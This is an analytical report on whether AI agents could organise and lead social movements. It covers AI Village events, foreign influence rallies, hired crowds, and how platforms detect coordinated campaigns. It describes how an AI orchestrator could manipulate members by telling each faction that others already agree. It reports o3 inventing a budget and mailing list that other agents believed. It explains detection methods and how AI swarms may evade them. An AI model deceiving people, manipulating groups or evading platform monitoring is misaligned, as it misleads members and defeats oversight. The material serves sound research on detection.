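The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online organising lets protests grow before their participants have learned to make decisions together. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system, and by doing this work they built an organisation that could handle disagreements. In 2013, by contrast, huge crowds gathered within days to defend Gezi Park in Istanbul. When the government offered talks, the protesters had no accepted way to choose representatives or agree on a response. Tufekci calls this a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that brought it together.

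An AI orchestrator could solve part of this problem by changing the plan in seconds and telling everyone at once. Members would still have to accept its right to decide. And if the AI had always booked the buses, members would not have learned how, so the freeze might begin when the AI disappeared.

Jo Freeman described a different weakness in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about women's liberation groups that refused to have leaders. Groups of friends who talked between meetings made the decisions, and the other members couldn't remove them because they had never been elected. An AI orchestrator in a supposedly leaderless group could have the same kind of hidden power, and it could talk privately to every member. It might tell each faction that most people already agreed with its plan, and few members would check what the others had been told. Freeman recommended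 assigning tasks openly, rotating them and sharing information widely. A group could apply this advice to an AI by publishing its messages to members and voting every six months on whether to keep it.

An AI leader could also disappear or change in ways that a human leader could not:

- **A platform or model provider could ban it.** If only the AI had the membership list, members might be unable to find one another.
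- **Its provider could retire the model.** Members could load its saved memories into another model, as some users did with spiral personas, but might disagree about whether the result was still their leader.
- **Its provider could alter it.** A group campaigning against OpenAI under the leadership of an OpenAI model would be letting its opponent control its leader. Running an open model on the group's own hardware would avoid this, at some expense.
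- **Someone could copy it.** Two copies might share the same memories and voice, and both could claim to be the original. A cryptographic key could show which copy had the original credentials, but members would still have to decide which one to follow.

Losing a leader does not always weaken a movement, because repression can make the leader a martyr. Retiring an AI leader might have the same effect, especially if the movement is campaigning against retiring models. #Keep4o lasted for months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which suggests that people will keep campaigning for a model they have lost. But its supporters were already doing the organising, so it doesn't show that a movement could survive losing an AI that had organised it.

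Movements also have to survive years when little happens. In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), Verta Taylor studied the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s, when it had little public support. The National Woman's Party kept demanding an Equal Rights Amendment. It was small, centralised and exclusive. Close friendships held its deeply committed members together, and some of them lived in its Washington headquarters. When the wider movement revived, the party could pass on its goal and its contacts.

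An AI could maintain a movement's archive and write to every member for twenty years without getting tired. But GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for only about 21 months, so the movement would probably need to replace its leader many times over that period. An AI also could not replace the friendships that kept women in the party when they had little hope of winning soon. If it wanted the movement to last, it might do better to help a small group of people become friends than to collect thousands of email addresses.

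### Who would hold the money and sign the lease?

AI systems have no legal standing, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. An AI cannot own a bank account, sign a lease in its own name or be a defendant in court, so a movement led by one would need people, or an organisation with human directors, to do these things.

People who sign contracts for an AI-led movement take on personal risk. In England, an unincorporated club has no legal existence separate from its members, so some of them have to sign its lease personally. Suppose an AI persuades a group's treasurer to rent a hall for a year at £500 a month, and the group collapses after three months. The treasurer could owe the remaining £4,500. Treasurers who understand this will want a say in what the AI spends.

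Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around the banks. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, so an agent could control money without legally owning it. But most landlords want a named tenant, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check their customers' identities. In practice, people control Truth Terminal's wallets, and donations to the AI Village's 2026 appeal went directly to the charity.

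The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a more ambitious route, in which a person sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that requires it to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. Bayern argued that the company might continue under some American laws and let the AI own property and make contracts through it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period.

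Liability rules could also affect whether AI companies allow their models to lead campaigns. Stanger and Schneier propose making the companies that build or deploy an automated system liable for its outputs, unless a human adopts those outputs as their own. Under that rule, a provider would have reason to stop its model from running a campaign under the model's own name. A human leader who read out a libellous speech written by the AI would take on responsibility for it.

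Still, one willing person can overcome most of these obstacles. Michael Samadi registered UFAIR after talking to Maya, and Ayrey set up a foundation for Truth Terminal.

### When human leaders take an AI's advice

A movement for AI interests would therefore probably have human leaders. They could chair meetings, negotiate, sign contracts and accept the blame, while an AI researched tactics, drafted speeches and kept track of volunteers. Many human movements for other causes may soon work this way too. The leaders would be a front if they only carried out the AI's instructions.

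Counting how often they follow its advice would not reveal this. Suppose a committee makes 100 decisions, and its members and the AI agree from the start on 90 of them. If the AI gets its way in nine of the ten disagreements, 99 per cent of the decisions match its advice. If it gets its way in only one, 91 per cent still do. An outsider would see similar rates in both cases, even though the AI controls the committee only in the first.

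To tell them apart, committee members could write down their own view before asking the AI, and then record who prevailed when they disagreed. Even this would not settle the matter, because an AI might win most disagreements by being right, as a good lawyer usually does, or by arguing better than the committee, which is plausible given how well AI performed against expert debaters. It could also have influenced the members' views earlier, by choosing which facts and options they saw. If a committee asks how to respond to a model's retirement and all three of the AI's suggestions involve keeping the model running, the AI has already made the most important decision, which is whether to oppose the retirement.

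The ability to replace the AI is better evidence of who is in charge. Human leaders who control the membership list, the money and the passwords could dismiss the AI or consult a different company's model. They could test their independence by working without the AI for a month. If they could not plan a meeting or explain the movement's aims, they would be leaders in name only. If they managed without it and sometimes made different choices than it would have, the movement would be theirs, even if an AI had founded it and written its first manifesto.

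An AI orchestrator that cared more about the result than about control would have reason to let this happen, since the committee could carry on after the provider shut the AI down.

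## Can AI agents bring people together in person?

A committee that can manage without its AI adviser has probably met in person many times. Movements also need crowds, because the displays of numbers and commitment that Tilly describes depend on people turning up somewhere. An AI agent can't attend either kind of gathering, so it has to persuade people to come and rely on some of them to run it.

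AI agents have brought people together in person on a small scale. Their two events with a known turnout drew 23 and 15 people, and human helpers did essential work for both. Humans who organise rallies from abroad face much the same difficulty of working at a distance, and they have done best when people were already angry and already following them. Distance therefore seems a smaller obstacle than the lack of a following.

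### A story in the park

After the AI Village's agents raised money for charity in spring 2025, AI Digest let them choose their next goal. They wanted to write an interactive story. A Twitter user suggested organising an event for 100 people, and the agents decided to do so to celebrate the story.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that the agents wrote the story within hours but spent weeks looking for somewhere to hold the event. Three agents sent venues a total of eight emails in 26 days. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, had made up a budget, and even that would not have covered the $7,500 that one venue wanted. Later o3 referred to a made-up mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, although several people told them it had never existed. AI Digest noticed that the other agents tended to believe o3's inventions and write them into their own memories.

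People got the plan back on track. Staff told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park, and found someone to stream the event online. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by an AI model, adds that the agents kept producing dead links to the sign-up form because they typed them from memory, until visitors to their chat taught them to paste links instead. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had signed up, but then found eight responses.

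On 18 June, Larissa Schiavo read the story aloud in Dolores Park, San Francisco, while the audience voted on what should happen next. She had seen a tweet from the agents the day before asking for someone to host. Attendance was 23 according to the recap and about 25 according to the model-written summary.

Schiavo recalls in *Primary Hope* that the attendees were mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. She had been working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. But she was not certain her help would benefit the agents, and says she volunteered mostly out of curiosity. She also admits she was flattered that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". So even an event that AI agents organised seems to have drawn people largely through one person's friends and colleagues,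 as human movements usually do.

### A park cleanup and an evening event

In February 2026 a larger group of agents had five days to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They used public complaint records to choose Devoe Park in New York and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, then asked for human helpers through AI Digest's formal request system. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, nobody replied.

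People who found the project on their own were more useful. One volunteer in San Francisco said the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Another, Alice, offered to publicise the project on Tumblr and arranged to bring a group of four to the New York cleanup. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. The agents had put the wrong address in their New York documents, which would have sent volunteers to a park three miles away, and they did not notice until the fourth day.

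Thirteen people signed up for the cleanups, ten of them in New York. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the cleanup there. The summary ends on the Friday before the New York cleanup and gives no turnout, so the sign-ups show only that people intended to come.

The agents had much more help in June 2026, when AI Digest asked some of them to organise an event in San Francisco. Schiavo, now assigned to assist them, offered two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose. The sign-up page was online the same day. After AI Digest's newsletter went out overnight, 37 people had said they were going. The total eventually passed 70, but AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) reports that 15 came.

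| | June 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Story reading in a park | Park cleanup | Showcase in a hired venue |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, early on, GPT-4.1 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and, until the day itself, Claude Fable 5 |
| Time to organise | About a month | Five days | Under a week |
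| Human help | A host, a livestreamer, advice from staff and visitors | A volunteer who recruited others | A paid venue, an experienced organiser and her friends |
| Sign-ups | 8 with two days left | 13 | More than 70 |
| Turnout | 23 | Not given | 15 |

About one in five people who signed up for the June 2026 event attended. In the Dutch peace campaign, about one in three people who told researchers they wanted to go did so, but signing up on an invitation page is weaker evidence of wanting to go than telling a researcher. Many people who sign up for free events don't attend in any case.

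Attendance fell from 23 to 15 despite better models, a proper venue and many more sign-ups. This doesn't show that newer agents are worse organisers, because these were single evenings a year apart and the earlier one had the attraction of being the first of its kind. The details of both 2026 events come from summaries that Claude models wrote, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. The showcase appears to be the most recent gathering that the Village's agents have organised.

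None of these events tested commitment to a cause. The agents invited people to hear a story, pick up litter or spend an evening with AI agents and a cake. Nobody had to oppose a company, put up with mockery or risk arrest. A movement also needs people to come back. The recap mentions an encore picnic after the 2025 event but gives no attendance figure. Schiavo is the clearest case of someone returning, though by 2026 helping the agents was her assigned role.

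### How people organise rallies from abroad

The Internet Research Agency's staff had never met the Americans they invited to rallies in 2016 either. Robert Mueller's 2019 report for the US Justice Department on Russian interference in the election describes their method. The staff used a fake American persona to announce a rally on social media, then wrote privately to the persona's followers to ask them to come. They picked a real American from those who showed interest to co-ordinate the event, and said they could not attend themselves because they had another commitment or were elsewhere in the country. They then told reporters to speak to the co-ordinator, and posted photographs after the rally.

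All of this happens by text, so an AI agent could attempt every step. The AI Village's agents did something similar when they found Schiavo through a tweet, although they told her who they were.

In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2018, Facebook counted 129 events that 13 of the Agency's pages had created. About 338,300 accounts saw them, 62,500 said they would attend, and another 25,800 said they were interested. Facebook did not know how many people went. Mueller found that some rallies drew few or no participants, while others drew hundreds.

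In the best-known case, the Agency used two of its pages to bring opposing groups to the same Houston street. It used Heart of Texas to organise a protest against the "Islamization" of the state outside an Islamic centre on 21 May 2016, and United Muslims of America to organise a rally in support of the centre at the same time and place. The committee's chairman, Richard Burr, said the Russians spent about $200 promoting the two events. Local press reported roughly a dozen people at the protest and several dozen at the rally. The hostility between the two groups already existed, and both pages already had hundreds of thousands of followers.

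A much larger crowd marched in New York on 12 November 2016, four days after the election. An Agency page aimed at black Americans had promoted the march under the slogan "Trump is not my president", and press reports put attendance in the thousands. But people in many American cities had been marching against Donald Trump all week, so many of these marchers would probably have protested without the Agency's invitation.

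Five years later, existing anger was not enough for a pro-Chinese network to bring people together in person. *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to Dozens of Social Media Platforms* (Serabian and Foster, 2021) describes how the network grew from hundreds of fake accounts attacking Hong Kong's democracy protests into an operation in at least seven languages. The security company Mandiant, where Serabian and Foster worked, later named it Dragonbridge, and it is also known as Spamouflage. Thousands of its posts urged Asian Americans to protest in New York on 24 April 2021 against racial injustice, according to Breaking Defense's *Mandiant details global Chinese influence campaign that sought to spark protests* (2021).

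New Yorkers were already holding large rallies against anti-Asian violence that spring. Dragonbridge tried to redirect this real grievance against claims that a Chinese laboratory had created COVID-19. According to NextShark's *Army of bots in China trolled 30 social media platforms*, the rally it called for never took place, although the network claimed success online. Unlike the Russian pages, Dragonbridge had few real followers to invite.

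Another Chinese campaign, HaiEnergy, apparently paid for its protesters. Mandiant found evidence that the campaign may have financed at least two small protests in Washington in 2022. One opposed an American ban on goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained many Uyghurs, and the other coincided with a conference on religious freedom. Atlas News' *Chinese Marketing Firm Orchestrates Pro-Beijing Influence Campaign in the US* (2023) reports that some of the hired protesters described themselves as musicians and actors and seemed not to know they were part of a pro-Chinese operation. Mandiant linked the campaign to Haixun, a Shanghai marketing firm. The Record's *Pro-China influence campaign allegedly financed staged protests in Washington* reports that Haixun's clients include Chinese police and government agencies, but that it is unclear whether the state paid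 for this campaign.

An AI campaign against model retirements would start with fewer sympathisers than Dragonbridge had, so it would need its own following even more than Dragonbridge did.

### How many people turn up for a human campaign?

A turnout of twenty-three people after a month's work by several advanced AI models looks less poor when compared with a protest that humans organised against OpenAI in March 2026.

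The protest was part of QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to stop using ChatGPT. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Its organisers claimed 1.5 million actions, such as cancelling a subscription or sharing the boycott call. On 3 March supporters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put the crowd at about three dozen, while the photographer Hunter (2026) put it at around a hundred in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01*.

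These two counts give one protester for every 42,000 or 15,000 claimed actions. Neither ratio means much, because one person can take several actions and nobody outside the campaign has checked the total. People also come and go during a protest, so two observers can honestly report different numbers.

The biggest problem is geography, because someone in Berlin could cancel a subscription but could hardly reach San Francisco that evening. If 2 per cent of the actions each came from a different person who lived close enough to attend, that would be 30,000 people, of whom between one in 300 and one in 830 turned up. The 2 per cent is a guess, but counting only that share of the actions instead of all of them changes the ratio fiftyfold.

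Platformer describes the protest as spur-of-the-moment, so the organisers also had little time to prepare. Other protests in those weeks drew more people. About 200 marched on Virginia's state capitol over data centres, and the organisers of a march past several AI companies' offices claimed up to 500 participants.

The QuitGPT crowd was not much bigger than the AI Village's, but it had come to confront a company. Local News Matters (2026) describes protesters chanting through a megaphone and holding signs in strong winds while security guards kept them off OpenAI's property. Many told Platformer that they had recently stopped using ChatGPT. They disagreed about much else, and Platformer's reporter doubted that they formed a coalition, but saw them exchange contact details before leaving. For a movement, those contacts would matter more than whether 36 or 100 people had come.

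### Could an AI hire a crowd?

An AI agent that can't attract people to an event could pay them to attend. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for in-person tasks, which include attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. In December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task* and offered to put a customer's sign on a busy street corner.

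RentAHuman has far more people looking for work than work to give them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. These tasks offered 12,049 places and had attracted 50,953 applications, but requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site earned nothing.

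Most of the customers also seem to be people. About a third of the tasks in February arrived through channels meant for software, though a person can use those too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 task listings at the end of May, with 676 requesters labeled as human and 72 as an agent or bot. Users or the platform supply these labels, so they may be wrong, and the 72 listings came from only 20 requester names. Nearly half of all listings required someone to act in the physical world. Two rival sites were almost empty.

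Still, an agent with money could probably assemble a crowd this way. At February's median price of $25 a person, 100 people would cost $2,500, but many of the cheapest tasks were online chores such as following an Instagram account, and attending an event in person would presumably cost more. The agent would also have to check that people had come. YeckehZaare found that in 37 per cent of listings the poster asked for a photograph as proof, and in 31 per cent for evidence of the worker's identity. Organisers of volunteers seldom need such proof, because people who care about the result have a reason to come even if nobody checks.

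People were hiring crowds long before AI agents could. In 2017 and 2018, actors in orange T-shirts attended public meetings in New Orleans to support a new power plant. They received about $60 each, or $200 if they spoke. The Lens, a local news site, exposed the arrangement in May 2018, after the city council had approved the plant. The council fined the power company, Entergy, $5 million but let the plant go ahead. Like the fake net neutrality comments, the hired actors did not give their sponsor any supporters who would act without pay.

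Payment can even weaken commitment that already exists. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) describes an experiment in which Israeli school students collected charitable donations door to door. Students who were paid 1 per cent of what they collected raised less than those who were paid nothing. The small payment seems to have made them see the work as a badly paid job rather than a good deed. An AI organiser that offered its volunteers $5 each to attend a vigil might get fewer of them to come than if it offered nothing.

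A hired crowd could still be useful at the beginning. In Granovetter's model, people are more likely to join when they see others taking part, and fifty paid people with signs are much harder to dismiss as fake than fifty online accounts. To test whether a real movement was forming, the organiser could pay people to attend one meeting, then invite them to a second without pay. Those who came back would count towards a movement, especially if they brought friends.

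### Which obstacles will better models remove?

Many of the agents' early failures were technical, and later models have largely overcome them. In 2025 the agents needed weeks to share a working sign-up link. A year later they had a sign-up page on the first day, built web apps for guests to use on their phones, and corrected a mistake in the venue's address before printing it on flyers. On the day of the event, Anthropic suspended access to one of the five organising agents because of a US export-control order, and the other four carried on.

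The agents had more trouble once the guests arrived. One took 69 seconds to respond to its cue to welcome the audience, and another fell silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers about what it was. Faster models with better vision should fix most of these problems.

Other obstacles are deliberate restrictions, though they look technical. The agents could not open some accounts without a phone number or identity documents, and the Claude models hesitated to tick a box declaring that they were not robots. Smarter agents may find ways around some of these rules, but an agent that follows them needs a human willing to help.

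The social obstacles show much less sign of shrinking. According to AI Digest, agents trying to reduce global poverty in October 2025 emailed more than 50 charities and aid groups and received no replies. Willison describes how the programmer Rob Pike reacted furiously that December to an unsolicited email from an AI Village agent thanking him for his contributions to computing. People have responded better when they found the agents first, by reading an article or following an account. But fewer people now follow the agents, as their second charity appeal showed. Tekofsky notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten a year later.

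This could get worse as the models improve. If thousands of agents can each organise an event in a week, people will receive many more invitations and will probably choose as they do now, by asking who else is going. An agent would then depend even more on people like Alice, who brought others with her. But Alice came to help clean a park, and she might not have brought anyone to a march for AI rights, since she wrote on Tumblr that she liked AI as something "we can know is just a machine".

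## What early warning signs could platforms monitor?

An AI agent that organises people leaves records with several companies. It recruits through social media accounts, may write with a model hosted by a provider, takes sign-ups on an event page and has to pay for any venue it hires. Each company could look for signs that an AI is directing a campaign, preferably before the campaign has many real members.

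Social platforms have the most practice at detecting covert campaigns because they have spent years searching for accounts that secretly work together. Their methods catch crude astroturfing well, but researchers have tested them on AI agents mainly in simulations. No known sign is reliable enough to justify removing a campaign automatically, so the signs are more useful for choosing which campaigns a person should examine.

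### How investigators find accounts that work together

Any single account in a fake campaign can look ordinary, so Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) compared accounts with one another in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, looking for a "surprising lack of independence".

Researchers first chose a kind of action that a fake campaign would probably repeat, such as sharing the same posts, uploading the same images or using the same hashtags in the same order. They then recorded which accounts had done what, and usually left out accounts that had done too little to judge.

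The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is, often with cosine similarity. Each account becomes a list of numbers, with one number for every post it could have shared. For accounts A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two accounts score 0 if they have no shared posts in common and 1 if they share exactly the same posts.

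Suppose Ana and Ben each shared two posts, one of them in common. If every post counts as 1, the top of the fraction is 1 and each length is √2, so their similarity is 0.5. But sharing a post that half the platform has shared means very little, so investigators often give rare posts more weight. If the post in common was viral (weight 1) and their other posts were rare (weight 3), their similarity falls to 1/10, or 0.1. If the post in common was rare and the others were viral, it rises to 9/10, or 0.9.

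The investigator then has to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on the pool of posts people choose from. If two people each shared 20 posts at random from 1,000 recent posts about chatbots, they would have 20 × 20 / 1,000, or 0.4, posts in common on average, so an overlap of 12 would be very unlikely. But people do not share posts at random. If both chose their 20 from the top 30 posts on the same forum, they would average about 13 in common, and an overlap of 12 would be normal.

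Comparing more accounts also produces more coincidental matches. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so a coincidence with one-in-a-million odds for any given pair would still occur about 50 times.

Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the records at random many times to see how much similarity arises by chance, but left this for later work. In two of their five case studies, they kept only the most similar 0.5 per cent of links between accounts. This rule always flags some accounts, even on a platform with no hidden campaigns. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) surveyed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found that the field still has no agreed model of what chance would produce, and that researchers typically choose their cut-offs arbitrarily.

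Finally, the investigator groups the linked accounts into clusters and reads what they posted. A person has to do this step because the calculation does not show why accounts are similar. In tweets from 22 October 2018, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts. All of these accounts had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that used its users' accounts to tweet at President Donald Trump after deaths from gun violence. Many of them may have belonged to real people who wanted stricter gun laws and had agreed to let the app post for them.

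Pacheco and colleagues had automation scores for accounts in three of their case studies. In two of them, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so looking for bots would not have reliably identified them.

### How well this works on human campaigns

The strongest evidence that the method works comes from Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. They studied campaigns that investigators had already exposed, and counted two accounts as linked if they had posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if they had reposted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times.

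On average, this rule caught 74 per cent of the accounts in each large campaign. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, it caught more than 80 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of a comparison group of ordinary users. This was a fairly demanding test, because Schoch and colleagues chose users from the same country who posted about as often as the fake accounts.

Staff paid to pose as many different citizens may copy and paste posts to save effort, because their sponsor cannot easily check how hard they work. Their fake accounts have also posted mostly during office hours and less on days off, whereas ordinary users were more active in the evening.

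Members of a real movement have no boss to satisfy, so they should behave differently. To check this, Schoch and colleagues examined a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its supporters openly co-ordinated to some extent, but by this measure they looked like ordinary users. This result is reassuring for real movements, but it comes from only one campaign.

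Twitter supplied most of the lists of fake accounts and may have found them by a similar method, which would make the rule look better than it is. But the rule also worked on a South Korean campaign whose account names came from secret service agents' laptops.

Some fake campaigns are harder to spot because their accounts don't act in unison. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no co-ordination over short periods in the links they shared, though later campaigns from both countries did show it.

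### What tests on AI agents have found

Schoch and colleagues attribute the copying and pasting in human-run campaigns to staff who find writing tedious. AI agents don't have that reason to copy, so duplicated text, which exposed many human campaigns, may become less common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI swarms to evade detectors that look for synchronized activity across accounts.

AI agents may still co-ordinate in ways investigators can see. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Forty played ordinary users, and ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but not how to co-ordinate. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they periodically proposed tactics, which another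 agent combined into a shared strategy.

| | Similarity of reposts | Similarity of original posts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who knew only the goal | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Operators who knew their teammates | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Operators who agreed on tactics | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary agents | 0.11 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

Even operators that did not know who else was working for the goal behaved much more alike than the ordinary agents did. Some of this similarity was built in, because all ten had instructions to promote the same hashtag. Orlando and colleagues measured the traces that a detector would use, but did not test whether a detector could find the operators. Operators made up one in five agents in the simulation, and would be far rarer and harder to find on a real platform.

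*IO Factory* simulated a much larger network, with up to 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Its score for co-ordinated posting reached the maximum in the main experiments, but the paper reports this score only for runs that included operators, so it does not show whether a crowd of ordinary agents would have scored lower. The simulation could still help researchers test detectors, because it records which accounts are operators.

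*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), another simulation study, concludes more pessimistically that manipulation by co-ordinated AI agents is fundamentally difficult to detect, partly because the agents resemble people, stay active and adapt to context.

Tools that judge accounts or messages one at a time also seem to be weakening. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram to test detectors, describes an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate against a network of AI-driven accounts. *TeleTwin* adds that tools for recognising machine-written text have limited reliability on short posts in several languages.

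Published accuracy figures can also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users, and recommends comparing them instead with people who post as often as bots do but are not co-ordinating with anyone. It also recommends training a detector on past elections and testing it on current discussion, since campaigns change.

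### Signs that an AI is organising people

Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave alike. An AI orchestrator trying to build a movement would also have to earn trust, find members, raise money and get people to attend events, which might leave other traces. The table lists some of these possible signs. Researchers have not measured how often they appear because there is no confirmed case of an AI-run movement.

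| Sign | Obstacle behind it | Who could see it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers whom no member has met | Trust | Social platform or event service, in part | Illness, distance or fear of reprisals |
| Members linked to the organiser but not to each other | Recruitment through friends | Social platform | A new group, or one built around a newsletter |
| Prompts passed on to recreate a persona | Keeping a leader | Social platform, model provider | Role-play, or attachment to a retired model |
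| Many accounts relaying one model's text | Reaching enough people | Model provider; a social platform sees only the posts | Supporters using the same writing or translation tool |
| Unexplained money | Paying for a campaign | Payment service | A private donor or poor bookkeeping |
| Paid attendance | Getting people to turn up | Payment service or hiring site | Wages for stewards, or travel expenses |
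| First calls for offline action | Getting people to turn up | Event service, social platform | Any real campaign that is growing |

Links between members may be the most informative sign of whether a movement is forming. A group of fifty has 1,225 possible pairs of members. If the organiser talks to everyone but only five pairs ever talk to each other, the group would probably fall apart without the organiser, whereas if 200 pairs are talking a year later, it may well survive. A platform could therefore track how much of a group's conversation takes place without the organiser. This measure would be of little use in the first month, when even the members of a sincere group may be strangers.

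Users with spiral personas already commonly pass on prompts, and as far as anyone knows, no orchestrator directs them. Platforms that monitored for prompt sharing would therefore find communities where a persona is spreading much more often than planned campaigns.

A call for offline action is hardly evidence of AI, because almost every movement eventually asks people to meet. But it is a sensible time to look for the other signs, since people may soon spend money or risk arrest because of what an organiser has told them. An event service could check whether anyone responsible for the event will be there. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency's invented organisers always made excuses for not attending their own rallies.

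No company would see the whole pattern. A model provider might notice one customer's agents writing to hundreds of people about the same protest, but it would not know who attended. The event service would have the guest list without knowing that an AI wrote the invitations. No provider would see agents that ran on an open model.

Many campaigns will also be partly human. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to run influence operations together before fully autonomous swarms appear. People would contribute local knowledge and credibility. An AI could direct such a campaign even if everyone has met its human organiser.

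### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 10,000 campaigns start in a year and AI agents run ten of them. A platform's test catches 90 per cent of AI-run campaigns and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag nine campaigns but also flag about 200 of the 9,990 that people run, so only about one flagged campaign in 23 would be AI-run.

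A second sign would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. If it appeared in 80 per cent of AI-run campaigns and 5 per cent of others, the platform would be left with about seven AI-run campaigns and ten human ones, so about 42 per cent of its suspicions would be correct. But it would now miss three of the ten AI-run campaigns.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a campaign is AI-run start at about 1 to 999. The first sign is 45 times as common in AI-run campaigns as in others (90 divided by 2), which raises the odds to about 1 to 22. The second is 16 times as common, which raises them to about 1 to 1.4.

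The calculation works only if human campaigns wrongly flagged by the first test are no more likely than other human campaigns to show the second sign. But one innocent cause often produces several signs. Suppose a disability group gives its members an app that drafts letters and posts them at nine every morning. The test flags the group once because its posts are similar and again because they appear at the same time. Both signs come from the app, so the second adds almost no evidence.

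| | AI-run campaigns | Human campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 10 | 9,990 |
| Show the first sign | 9 | 200 |
| Also show the second, if the signs are independent | 7 | 10 |
| Also show the second, if half the false alarms share a cause | 7 | 100 |

In the last row, only about 7 per cent of the remaining campaigns are AI-run, barely more than with the first sign alone. Signs from different kinds of records are more likely to be independent. For example, a payment from an unknown source has little to do with whether members write alike.

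The false-positive rate that Schoch and colleagues found also looks less impressive at this scale. If a platform had a million active accounts and 1,000 of them were fake, a rule that caught 80 per cent of the fakes and flagged 1 per cent of the real ones would flag 800 fake accounts and about 10,000 real ones.

These results depend heavily on how common AI-run campaigns are, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 10,000 campaigns were AI-run, the first test alone would flag 90 of them and about 200 human campaigns, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. The test would become more useful as AI-run campaigns became more common, unless they also became harder to detect.

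A platform can tolerate a high rate of false alarms if an alarm only prompts a person to look more closely. A small team could review 209 flagged campaigns in a year. Deleting them automatically would stop the nine run by AI but also silence 200 human groups.

### The harm of calling sincere people bots

Real people have been falsely accused of being bots before. In April 2018, British officials said the Twitter account @Ian56789 was a Russian bot, and the man who ran it then appeared on Sky News to show that he was a person.

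A more difficult case arose that July, when Facebook removed a page called Resisters that it had correctly linked to fake accounts. It also removed the page's event, a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. Five genuine pages were helping to host the event, and real activists objected that the protest was theirs. It went ahead in August, and the counter-protesters far outnumbered the white nationalists.

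Mixtures like this are common. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* says such operations combine orchestrated and spontaneous behaviour. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites earlier research on sincere activists who became "unwitting agents" of a state's campaign. If a platform removed everyone connected to the fake accounts, it would punish the people those accounts had deceived.

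Platforms' rules also differ on what counts as an offence. Mannocci and colleagues describe how teenagers on TikTok reserved seats at a 2020 Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts. People can also hide their identities without doing harm, as some protesters did during the Arab Spring to avoid government surveillance.

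Researchers know little about what innocent co-ordination looks like. Mannocci and colleagues found that almost all studies concentrate on harmful behaviour, and that nobody has studied co-ordination that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless. They also warn that authorities could use detection tools to silence minorities.

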